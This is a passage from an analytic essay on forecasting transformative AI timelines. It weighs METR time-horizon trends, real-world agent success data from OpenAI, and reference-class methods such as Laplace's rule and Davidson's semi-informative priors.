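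Reliability is another problem, because some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't estimate a 99% horizon from its current tests. It would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

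The most serious limit for long-range forecasts is that nobody has defined what a very long horizon means. Kwa calls speculation about the effects of a months- or years-long horizon "fraught". Most human projects of that length involve other people, and METR has no tasks in which the AI goes back and forth with a person. So a three-year horizon might mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa still stands by the long-run doubling time and the extrapolation to one-month tasks in 2030, but most forecasts for 2040 depend on a much broader claim.

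### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

On METR's graph, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are equally hard for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and then fitted a flexible curve *f* that converts human time into difficulty for AI. In simplified form, a model's chance *p* of completing a task that takes a human time *t* is

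$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *a* is the model's ability and *b* sets how much a task's difficulty matters. METR's method assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found it close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, while the next tenfold increase requires a much larger gain.

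This mostly changes the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those estimates move outside METR's published intervals, while the estimates for the strongest models barely change. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability and rescaled it, they got almost exactly METR's original points. The record of fast, steady improvement therefore still holds, although METR's graph may be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of time.

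The result matters for longer forecasts because METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and there is no reason in advance to expect *f* to stay straight after that. Going from 30 hours to METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours takes about two and a half doublings, or 17 months at the seven-month pace. If ability kept growing at the same rate but *f* were twice as steep in that range, the increase would take nearly three years. If *f* were flat, it could take a few weeks. We can't tell from the existing data which to expect.

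Nguyen and Fithian also list conditions for a time horizon to be meaningful. They checked whether the time a task takes humans predicts AI success and whether equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains, but they assumed the other conditions, including that the tasks represent real work. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but they cite studies that found it a poor predictor on video tasks and across a broad range of economically relevant work. On that kind of work, a single time horizon may not be very informative, even if it is measured carefully.

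### Naam's evidence from inside AI companies

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared forecasts based on test scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI completed real tasks given to it by their own staff. Naam calculated that AI at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent figure was nine minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and faulty tools.

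For comparison, Naam extended METR's 80% horizon using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which about five points correspond to one doubling. The resulting horizons, roughly nine and six hours, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than in these extrapolations, so the gap was widening.

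Part of the gap arises because the sources' figures are based on different people's time. METR timed skilled professionals, but an expert in the exact problem might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied at OpenAI, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

A constant gap, like a constant error in METR's tests, would only delay the forecast dates. The delay here would be about five doublings, or three years at the seven-month pace. Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly makes up differences like this, so the argument depends mainly on whether real-world growth is slower.

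#### What OpenAI's figures imply about growth

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. On tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures allow a rough check on Naam. We place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month. This gives the following horizons.

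| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Measured at a 50% success rate, AI's performance on real work at OpenAI seems to have improved about as fast as on METR's tests, though from a much lower level. At 80%, it hardly improved, which fits Naam's finding. AI got much better at long tasks it used to fail, but it still failed many short ones. A forecaster who expects AI to replace workers unsupervised should therefore give more weight to the slower growth at 80%.

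The calculation uses only two points for each month. The 80% figures also require extending the curve down to tasks much shorter than two hours. For those tasks, Naam's analysis of the full data is better evidence.

The tasks may also have changed. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. This could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because success varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If tasks were split evenly between these two kinds, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would be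 about 66% with no change in the models. The change in tasks could also lower the overall rate, because staff may hand over harder tasks as their trust in AI grows.

#### Replies to Naam

Richard Hanania sides with Naam in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* and quotes a critic, Mouthy Infidel, who argues that rapid exponential growth across several measures of AI ability, including METR's, suggests short timelines. This doesn't answer Naam, because these measures are also tests and could all overstate performance at work for the same reasons.

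A better reply is that AI can speed up work it can't finish alone. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. AI may still have made those tasks much faster. In a later survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power for three months to keep their coding agents. This is weak evidence because nobody had to give anything up, but the answer would be surprising if the agents were useful only for 16-minute jobs.

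METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast also supports this reply, because it is based on the models the research produced rather than on how often agents finished individual tasks. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the size of the speed-up surprised METR's own team, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam criticizes Anthropic's redactions to METR's report and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

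Naam's data are therefore evidence against forecasts based on reading METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that AI will speed up research under human supervision.

### Work that software can't score

Several groups have tried to test AI on work closer to a real job. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment based on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote them set down their research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

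The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a longer time horizon on scored tasks wouldn't obviously keep agents from abandoning their best ideas on the first day.

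Epoch AI similarly tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet".

METR has also proposed a measure closer to what an employer cares about. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human produce the same improvement for the same money. AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 worth of human work. Six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. These results come from one contest, the human costs are very uncertain, and newer models might do better. If METR repeated the test for several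 years and on other projects, the resulting trend would be better evidence about adoption than the trend in task length is.

Even a good result there wouldn't guarantee adoption. When an early version of Claude Mythos reached the top of METR's range in May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that American companies wouldn't hand over control because of that record alone. OpenAI trusts its agents more than most companies do, but as of August high-level planning still made up a minimal share of its researchers' use of them.

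### Tasks that AI can't do yet

A trend can overstate what AI will do, but it can also leave out abilities that don't exist yet. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do a little, but works badly for tasks it can't do at all.

Erdil cites as evidence a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of the AI of their time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. Shortly afterward, systems that learn from examples took over the field. Later that decade, many economists thought of AI as a cheap way to make predictions. In a 2016 table of what AI could do, the computer scientist Andrew Ng didn't mention programming,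 mathematics or answering questions, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025.

Erdil applies the same criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, Acemoglu started from the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumed that 23% of this was worth automating, and estimated that automating a task would cut its cost by about 15%. Erdil thinks this calculation is reasonable for slightly better versions of the language models of the time, but that most of the economic gains should come from tasks AI can't do yet, which the calculation leaves out.

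In all of Erdil's examples, AI gained abilities that people hadn't expected. Some old forecasts also predicted abilities that didn't arrive on time, so the examples support wider ranges in both directions more than they support a particular early date.

For tasks that AI can't do, Erdil suggests reasoning from the human brain, which shows that these tasks are possible with limited resources. By his estimates, AI developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, its training data, so they lack only an equally good learning algorithm. He takes 10⁴⁵ computing operations as an upper limit on what evolution needed to find one, and estimates that people have used up to 10³⁰ so far. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining fifteen powers of ten. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the fifteen, the chance of success by then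 is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, but then argues that the chance should be significantly higher than 10%, since people can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The 20% comes almost entirely from assuming that each power of ten is equally likely, and there isn't much evidence for that assumption. The method at least gives some probability to abilities that have no trend, which extrapolation can't do.

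OpenAI's data contain both kinds of task. Agents already completed some four- to eight-hour tasks in March, so extending that success rate for another year is sensible. It is much harder to extrapolate how well agents will decide which research ideas matter. According to the Russian report on OpenAI, researchers in two areas credited people with every main idea behind the company's latest models, while in a third some had developed ideas together with an agent. One researcher was confident of being a better judge than AI of which ideas were worth pursuing, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

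### Why the trends don't prove short timelines either

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues against expecting AI to automate all remote work within a few years. People who expect this usually say that AI has improved so fast that there can't be much left to do. Erdil asks which trend they are extrapolating. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and extrapolating the slow change in workers' share of US income would put that automation a century or more away.

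Erdil thinks revenue is probably the most reliable trend to use. He prefers Nvidia's because the chipmaker publishes results every quarter and sells to large technology companies and other buyers as well as to AI developers. His threshold is $20 trillion a year, his rough estimate of world wages for jobs that people can do from home. He multiplies the US figure of about $7.4 trillion by four, which gives about $30 trillion, and then lowers the result because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach the threshold in seven or eight years. If it grew by the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries.

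Erdil expected something in between, with a median of about 20 years and a 30% chance of full automation within ten. His main precedent for a slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but at most twice more, after inflation, in the next 25 years.

The threshold could be too high or too low. If AI became much cheaper than the workers it replaced, it could do all their work while chip revenue stayed far below $20 trillion. But companies buy chips in the hope of future customers, so revenue can also rise well before AI does the work. Even so, Erdil's forecast is easier to argue with than one based on how impressive AI seems, because anyone can see how the number was calculated and update it with newer revenue figures.

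The two essays are consistent. Acemoglu's estimate left out abilities that don't exist yet, and although new abilities will probably appear, that doesn't tell us when. Erdil disagrees with people who expect AGI soon mostly about whether AI can speed up its own development before it has automated much of the economy. He thought a researcher's job would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that shortages of computing power and real-world data would hold back automated research. He gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would become ten times faster within a decade without much more computing power. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against this view, because AI seems to have sped up research there while most remote work still needs people. But a twofold speed-up is much less than a tenfold one, and computing power at Anthropic was growing at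 the same time.

### A test for any long-range claim

Before using a trend to support a claim about the 2030s or 2040s, a forecaster can write down the level the trend has to reach, why reaching it would make the claim true, and what observation would show that the claim is still false at that level.

| Claim | Threshold | Why crossing it would imply the claim | What would show that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
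| AI can do a software engineer's month-long projects | A 50% METR horizon of 167 hours | The test projects are like the real ones | Companies try it, and engineers still have to rescue most projects |
| AI research no longer depends on human researchers | AI does more than half of the research at a leading company | The rest is easy to automate or unimportant | Progress slows whenever people stop choosing the ideas |
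| AI has automated remote work | AI revenue of $20 trillion a year | Customers are paying for AI in place of staff | Employers still spend as much as before on remote workers |

The threshold in the second row is close to one that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a signal to reconsider long timelines. The closer a threshold is to the long-range claim, the easier it is to argue from one to the other, but there is usually less data to extrapolate. The record for METR's horizon goes back to 2019, but connecting it to the claim takes the most argument. Nobody has a comparable record of how much research AI does without people.

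OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern" shows why the exact threshold matters. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed to complete about two-thirds of four- to eight-hour tasks on their own. These can both be true because the definition allows for human help. OpenAI didn't claim that the system could replace junior researchers, so a forecaster who read the announcement that way would be using the wrong threshold.

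The forecast that AI will reach a lifetime-long horizon around 2040 fails this test because METR hasn't defined whether an AI with such a horizon would work alone or with a manager. A forecaster could fix that by choosing one meaning and saying what AI should be able to do by 2030 if the forecast is on track, such as running a six-month project with one meeting a week.

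## Choose a reference class and see what it implies

A forecaster who doubts that any measured trend is a good guide to the 2040s can use *reference-class forecasting* instead. This means collecting past cases that resemble the present one, counting how often the outcome occurred among them, and using that frequency as a starting probability. Planners use it for railways and bridges, which have many close precedents. Transformative AI has no close precedents, so forecasters have to use looser comparisons, and which one they choose can change the estimate from a few percent to more than half.

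### Why it works for railways

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. Each member estimated how long the book would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. Although his own estimate had been as short as everyone else's, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

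In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used this story to distinguish two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the *inside view* works from the details of the case, such as the plan and the remaining steps. One taking the *outside view* ignores those details and looks only at how a class of similar cases turned out.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the outside view into a routine procedure. Suppose a city budgets $1 billion for a railway and knows the final cost of 50 earlier lines. If 25 of them went at least 40% over budget and ten went at least 60% over, then $1.4 billion has an even chance of being enough and $1.6 billion has an 80% chance. The city can work this out without knowing anything about tunnels or soil. Flyvbjerg (2006) explains in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that project forecasts go wrong because planners are too optimistic and some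 deliberately understate costs to win approval. Forecasting from past outcomes avoids both problems. Britain made the method mandatory for infrastructure in 2003, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

The railway example depends on having many finished cases, built under fairly similar conditions, with costs that anyone can look up. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that even for large projects, questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies. For AI, the nearest substitutes are past predictions of human-level AI, earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy, past changes in economic growth, and other ambitious research goals.

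### Past predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many similar predictions followed. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of a limited set of predictions, which found that people tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

If forecasters always answer "about twenty years", we learn almost nothing from their answer about when AGI will arrive. A new forecast of 2046 is then weak evidence that AGI will arrive by that year, but it isn't evidence that AGI will take longer. This reference class consists of forecasters rather than technologies, so it mainly helps us decide how much to trust a forecaster.

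Some forecasting methods also did better than others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues agree that most attempts to forecast AI went badly, but point to an exception. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data for a forecast two years ahead, and Kasparov was rated on the same scale as the programs, but a forecast of AGI in the 2040s has neither advantage.

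### Electricity, computers and the internet

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with *general-purpose technologies*, which are inventions that most industries end up using. According to the paper, electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. People had to develop useful products, train workers, reorganize companies and change laws. The technology behind the web was mostly in place by the mid-1990s, but web applications took another ten to twenty years to reach their potential.

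In the usual example, many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 2026 that studying this case helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers.

Krugman thinks two other periods deserve equal weight. Productivity grew quickly after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the productivity boom that came with computers in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity will expect a large gain after a long delay, while one who compares it with the computer boom may expect a gain that fades within about a decade.

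The comparison also needs a starting date. Electricity produced large productivity gains in factories roughly forty years after the first public power stations opened. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same delay puts AI's large gains around 2062. The web's delay of ten to twenty years gives 2032 to 2042. If we should count from the invention of AGI instead, neither delay gives a date yet, because AGI hasn't been built.

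#### Why Narayanan and Kapoor won't describe 2045

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, though people often take this view to mean that AI will soon stop improving. A longer METR time horizon is therefore not evidence against this view. Better evidence would be companies and public institutions changing how they work much faster than they did with earlier technologies.

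They expected 2027 to look much like 2025. They decline when asked to describe 2035 or 2045, and don't consider this a weakness. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They also think people's choices can lead to very different futures.

The main objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI, unlike electricity, might speed up its own adoption. An AI that can do most office work might also write the software, train the staff and redesign the company. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. For example, whether AI can replace medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, and they think we shouldn't and won't. Air traffic control still relies on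 mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not upgrading it are obvious.

This reply is convincing for hospitals and airports but less so for businesses that can reorganize without anyone's permission. AI developers are one example. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast suggests that adoption there took a few years at most. The history of electricity is therefore better evidence about the whole economy than about AI research.

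### Past changes in economic growth

Using only the recent past as a reference class can also rule out changes that do happen. The Economist's *The AI boom* points out that the sustained growth that came with steam and the faster growth that came with electricity were both unprecedented. Someone in 1750 who looked only at the previous thousand years would have given the Industrial Revolution almost no chance.

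The economist Robin Hanson looks at growth over all of human history. He roughly estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after industry developed. Growth became about 250 times as fast in the first change and about 67 times as fast in the second. If a third change sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

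Hanson's comparison shows that growth has sped up enormously before, so we can't rule out another such change. But it includes only two cases, thousands of years apart, which are a poor guide to when a third would come.

In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a continuous curve to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. In his model, a larger economy produces more ideas, which make it grow faster. Output eventually becomes infinite, as AI time horizons do on the superexponential curves, and his median date for this was 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that growth might become explosive.

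The early figures in such a series are historians' guesses, and the most recent ones fit badly, because the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the 1950s and 1960s. Kapoor and Narayanan read the same history more cautiously, noting that growth has rarely accelerated in this way, that the internet barely affected it, and that even during the Industrial Revolution it averaged less than 3% a year. The Industrial Revolution mattered so much because this growth lasted for decades.

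### Laplace's rule and the choice of starting date

We can also treat AGI as a goal that researchers have been trying to reach for a known number of years, and ask how likely they are to reach it soon given that they have failed so far. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for problems like this. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how many times it has risen before.

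Suppose researchers have the same chance of success every year, but we have no idea what it is, so at the start we consider every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Each failure makes the high values less plausible. After *T* years of failure, the chance that the next year also fails is (*T* + 1)/(*T* + 2). For several years in a row, we multiply the yearly chances:

$$\frac{T+1}{T+2}\times\frac{T+2}{T+3}\times\dots\times\frac{T+n}{T+n+1}=\frac{T+1}{T+n+1}$$

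Almost everything cancels. The chance of at least one success in the next *n* years is whatever remains:

$$P=\frac{n}{T+n+1}$$

AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so *T* is 70 in 2026. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 10/81, or 12%, and within 25 years it is 25/96, or 26%.

But a forecaster could reasonably date the serious attempt to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and most of the field turned to *deep learning*, the method behind today's systems. *T* is then 14, and the chances rise to 40% and 62.5%. Changing the start date alone more than triples the chance for the next ten years. A forecaster who chooses 2012 is arguing that deep learning can lead to AGI and earlier methods couldn't, which is an inside-view claim about technology that Laplace's rule can't test.

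### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to keep the useful part of this calculation and correct its worst assumption. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet.

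Laplace's rule gives this person a strange starting point, a 50% chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year chance also depends on how long we assume each attempt lasts. It is 83% if each attempt lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month. By 2026 this choice hardly matters. Monthly attempts since 1956 give a 12.5% chance for the next decade, and yearly ones give 12.3%. But the extreme optimism about the first year still raises both estimates.

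Davidson therefore chose a much lower *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year. If we write it as 1/*N* and otherwise learn from failure as Laplace's rule does, the formula becomes

$$P=\frac{n}{N+T+n-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability is 1/300, which implies that in 1956 AGI had an even chance of arriving within about 300 years. The table compares Laplace's rule with Davidson's estimate for several starting dates, counting to 2026.

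| Work began in | Laplace, next 10 years | Laplace, next 25 years | 1/300, next 10 years | 1/300, next 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 (Industrial Revolution) | 4% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 1956 (Dartmouth workshop) | 12% | 26% | 3% | 6% |
| 2000 (computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable) | 27% | 48% | 3% | 7% |
| 2012 (deep learning) | 40% | 62.5% | 3% | 7% |

Under Laplace's rule, the starting date determines the estimate because the record of failure is the only reason for doubt. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the starting date matters little because the estimate is low from the beginning. Seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Researchers' failure to build AGI since 1956 is therefore weak evidence that it is far off. Davidson calculated that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must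 have thought, before the research started, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

#### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

The result now depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimated using four reference classes. One was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was technologies that transformed work and society, which are rare. From the four classes, he settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

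If AGI were a typical member of the first class, an even chance within 75 years would mean a first-trial probability of about 1/76, higher than anything in Davidson's range. But all eleven of his examples were completed, and a fair sample would also include goals that scientists are still pursuing or have given up. Davidson called all his arguments for the range fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more, whereas a planner with data on 50 finished railway lines has a much narrower range of reasonable estimates.

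A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide that Epoch AI published in 2022, called the method useless, arguing that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had expected objections like this, and he also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that early success is nearly impossible. After a few decades, the yearly chance of success in those models was within a factor of two of the chance in his own. The form of the model therefore seems to matter less than the numbers a forecaster puts into it, although Davidson tested only a few alternatives.

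#### Counting by effort instead of years

A year in which the world trains enormous AI systems probably has a better chance of producing AGI than a year in the 1970s did. Davidson allowed for this by also counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, as one attempt at AGI. In 2021, he used these counts to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

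| Attempts measured by | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate nearly quadruples from the first row to the last because Davidson expected computing power to grow very quickly, which would allow many attempts within a few years.

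A simple calculation with Laplace's rule shows how the forecast depends on future growth in computing power. Suppose each doubling of computing power is one attempt. If it doubled every two years from 1956 to 2010 and has doubled twice a year since then, there have been about 59 attempts. Twenty more in the next decade would give a 25% chance of AGI, about twice the result from counting years. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, there would be only five more attempts and the chance would be 8%. A forecaster who counts this way also has to forecast spending and chip supply, so the method no longer avoids the question of whether a trend will last.

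Davidson set the weights for his overall estimate by intuition, giving equal starting weight to all three ways of counting and some weight to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts this with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which explicitly modeled how much computing power transformative AI would need. Cotra gave it a 15% chance by 2036, 15 or 16 years ahead, which was twice Davidson's estimate. Her estimate reached 50% by 2052, while Davidson's was still below 20%. The definitions aren't identical, but most of the disagreement comes from the methods. Cotra's model included an amount of computing power that would probably be enough, and Davidson deliberately left out any such endpoint.

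He also left out how capable AI already was. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low, because AI can now write most of a company's code.

### What people mean by the outside view

Davidson could say exactly which past cases he was using. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that most people who appeal to the outside view can't. He had noticed the term being used for at least seven methods, including:

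- counting outcomes in a reference class
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- deferring to a large group of people
- distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction

Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He worried that the good reputation of reference-class forecasting makes the other uses seem more credible. Someone who says that transformative AI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird, and listeners can't tell which. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

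He also thought the outside view works best when there are many earlier cases, so he disagreed with the common claim that we have to use it for AGI because nobody has seen AGI before. A reference class needs a large sample and a close resemblance, and anything less is only an analogy. By that standard, Flyvbjerg's railways are a reference class, while electricity and Hanson's two changes in growth are analogies. One commenter on the essay said that calling Hanson's argument an outside view overstated its strength.

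Other readers defended the distinction. One wrote that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their judgement, and that people also misuse words like "truth" without anyone proposing to drop them. Another thought the methods on each list did have something in common, because outside methods look for patterns and inside methods look for causes. On this view, neither kind is better in general. Kokotajlo thought the milder advice to ask people what they mean was very sensible, but he stood by his stronger version.

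The best argument for keeping some form of outside view is that detailed reasoning about AI has often misled people who knew the subject well, such as Simon, who understood the AI of 1965 as well as anyone. A detailed argument can feel convincing because each step is plausible, even when it omits the obstacle that will matter most. People who share a technical picture also tend to miss the same obstacle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Historical frequencies at least include the effect of obstacles nobody foresaw.

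Flyvbjerg's point about deliberate misstatement also matters here. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people inside AI companies have commercial reasons to make particular predictions. Ilya Sutskever, for example, had an incentive to promote ever-larger models while OpenAI was raising money. He spoke of running out of training data once he led a startup with much less capital than its rivals. These incentives are a good reason to want some evidence from outside the companies, though they don't show that he was wrong either time.

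### Neither method is enough alone

Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation among the things people call the outside view. He also lists it under the inside view when it comes with an argument for why the trend is the right one to extend, and both descriptions are fair. Someone who extends METR's time horizon trend treats the next doubling as another member of a class of about a dozen past doublings. It resembles them very closely, which is why the method works well one year ahead. But those doublings come from a single series, measured while a few companies were rapidly increasing their spending. If the spending stops growing, all the past doublings stop being good precedents at once.

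Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts on 53 technologies come closer to a proper reference class, because each case is a whole trend. They show how far a trend like METR's may stray from its extrapolated path, but not whether AI will transform the economy.

The other reference classes give probabilities ranging from 5% to 57% that someone will build AGI by the end of 2046, twenty years from now, so they rule out very little. Laplace's rule gives 22% if the work began in 1956 and 57% if it began in 2012. If it began in 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 5% and one of 1/100 gives 11%.

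A reference class gives a confident forecast only if the inputs are extreme. To get a chance below 1%, a forecaster who counts from 1956 has to assume that AGI then had only an even chance of arriving within about 1,900 years. To get 90% from Laplace's rule, the forecaster has to start counting in 2025. Someone may have good reasons for either degree of confidence, but they must come from an argument about how AI works or how societies adopt it.

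A trend alone is no better, because the forecaster still has to argue that it will last and that it measures the right ability. Reference classes are useful for checking that argument. If the argument implies that AI will spread through hospitals in two years, the slower spread of electricity and the web is a good reason to ask why hospitals would adopt AI so much faster.

### When base rates underestimate AI

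Forecasters are commonly advised to start from a base rate. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for testing and training AI forecasters, includes instructions to set the base rate before looking at the details, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story doesn't dominate the forecast. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

Forecasters usually do best by starting from a base rate and making small adjustments, but in 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, observed that questions about AI seem to be an exception. Skilled forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. Alexander suggests that reasoning from a big idea, which usually does worse than using a base rate, may do better in this field. The big idea here would be *scaling laws*, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train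 them with more data and computing power.

In one of his examples, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, and it did. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since a foundation offered prizes for them, or about 4% per year. The forecast was close to that rate, though the forecasters may not have used it. But the rate describes how fast humans solved the problems, and AI's mathematical ability was improving quickly, so a trend would have been a better guide.

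Some experts doubt that the forecasters' misses need explaining. Even for a perfect forecaster, events rated at 5% should happen one time in twenty, and AI's abilities tend to improve together, so the long list of misses may amount to a single miss. Forecasts could be about right or even too high from now on. Suppose forecasters gave a 5% chance to each of ten AI achievements and all ten happened. The chance of that would be about one in ten trillion if the achievements were independent, but 5% if they all depended on the same underlying advance. Counting each miss separately therefore greatly exaggerates the evidence against the forecasters.

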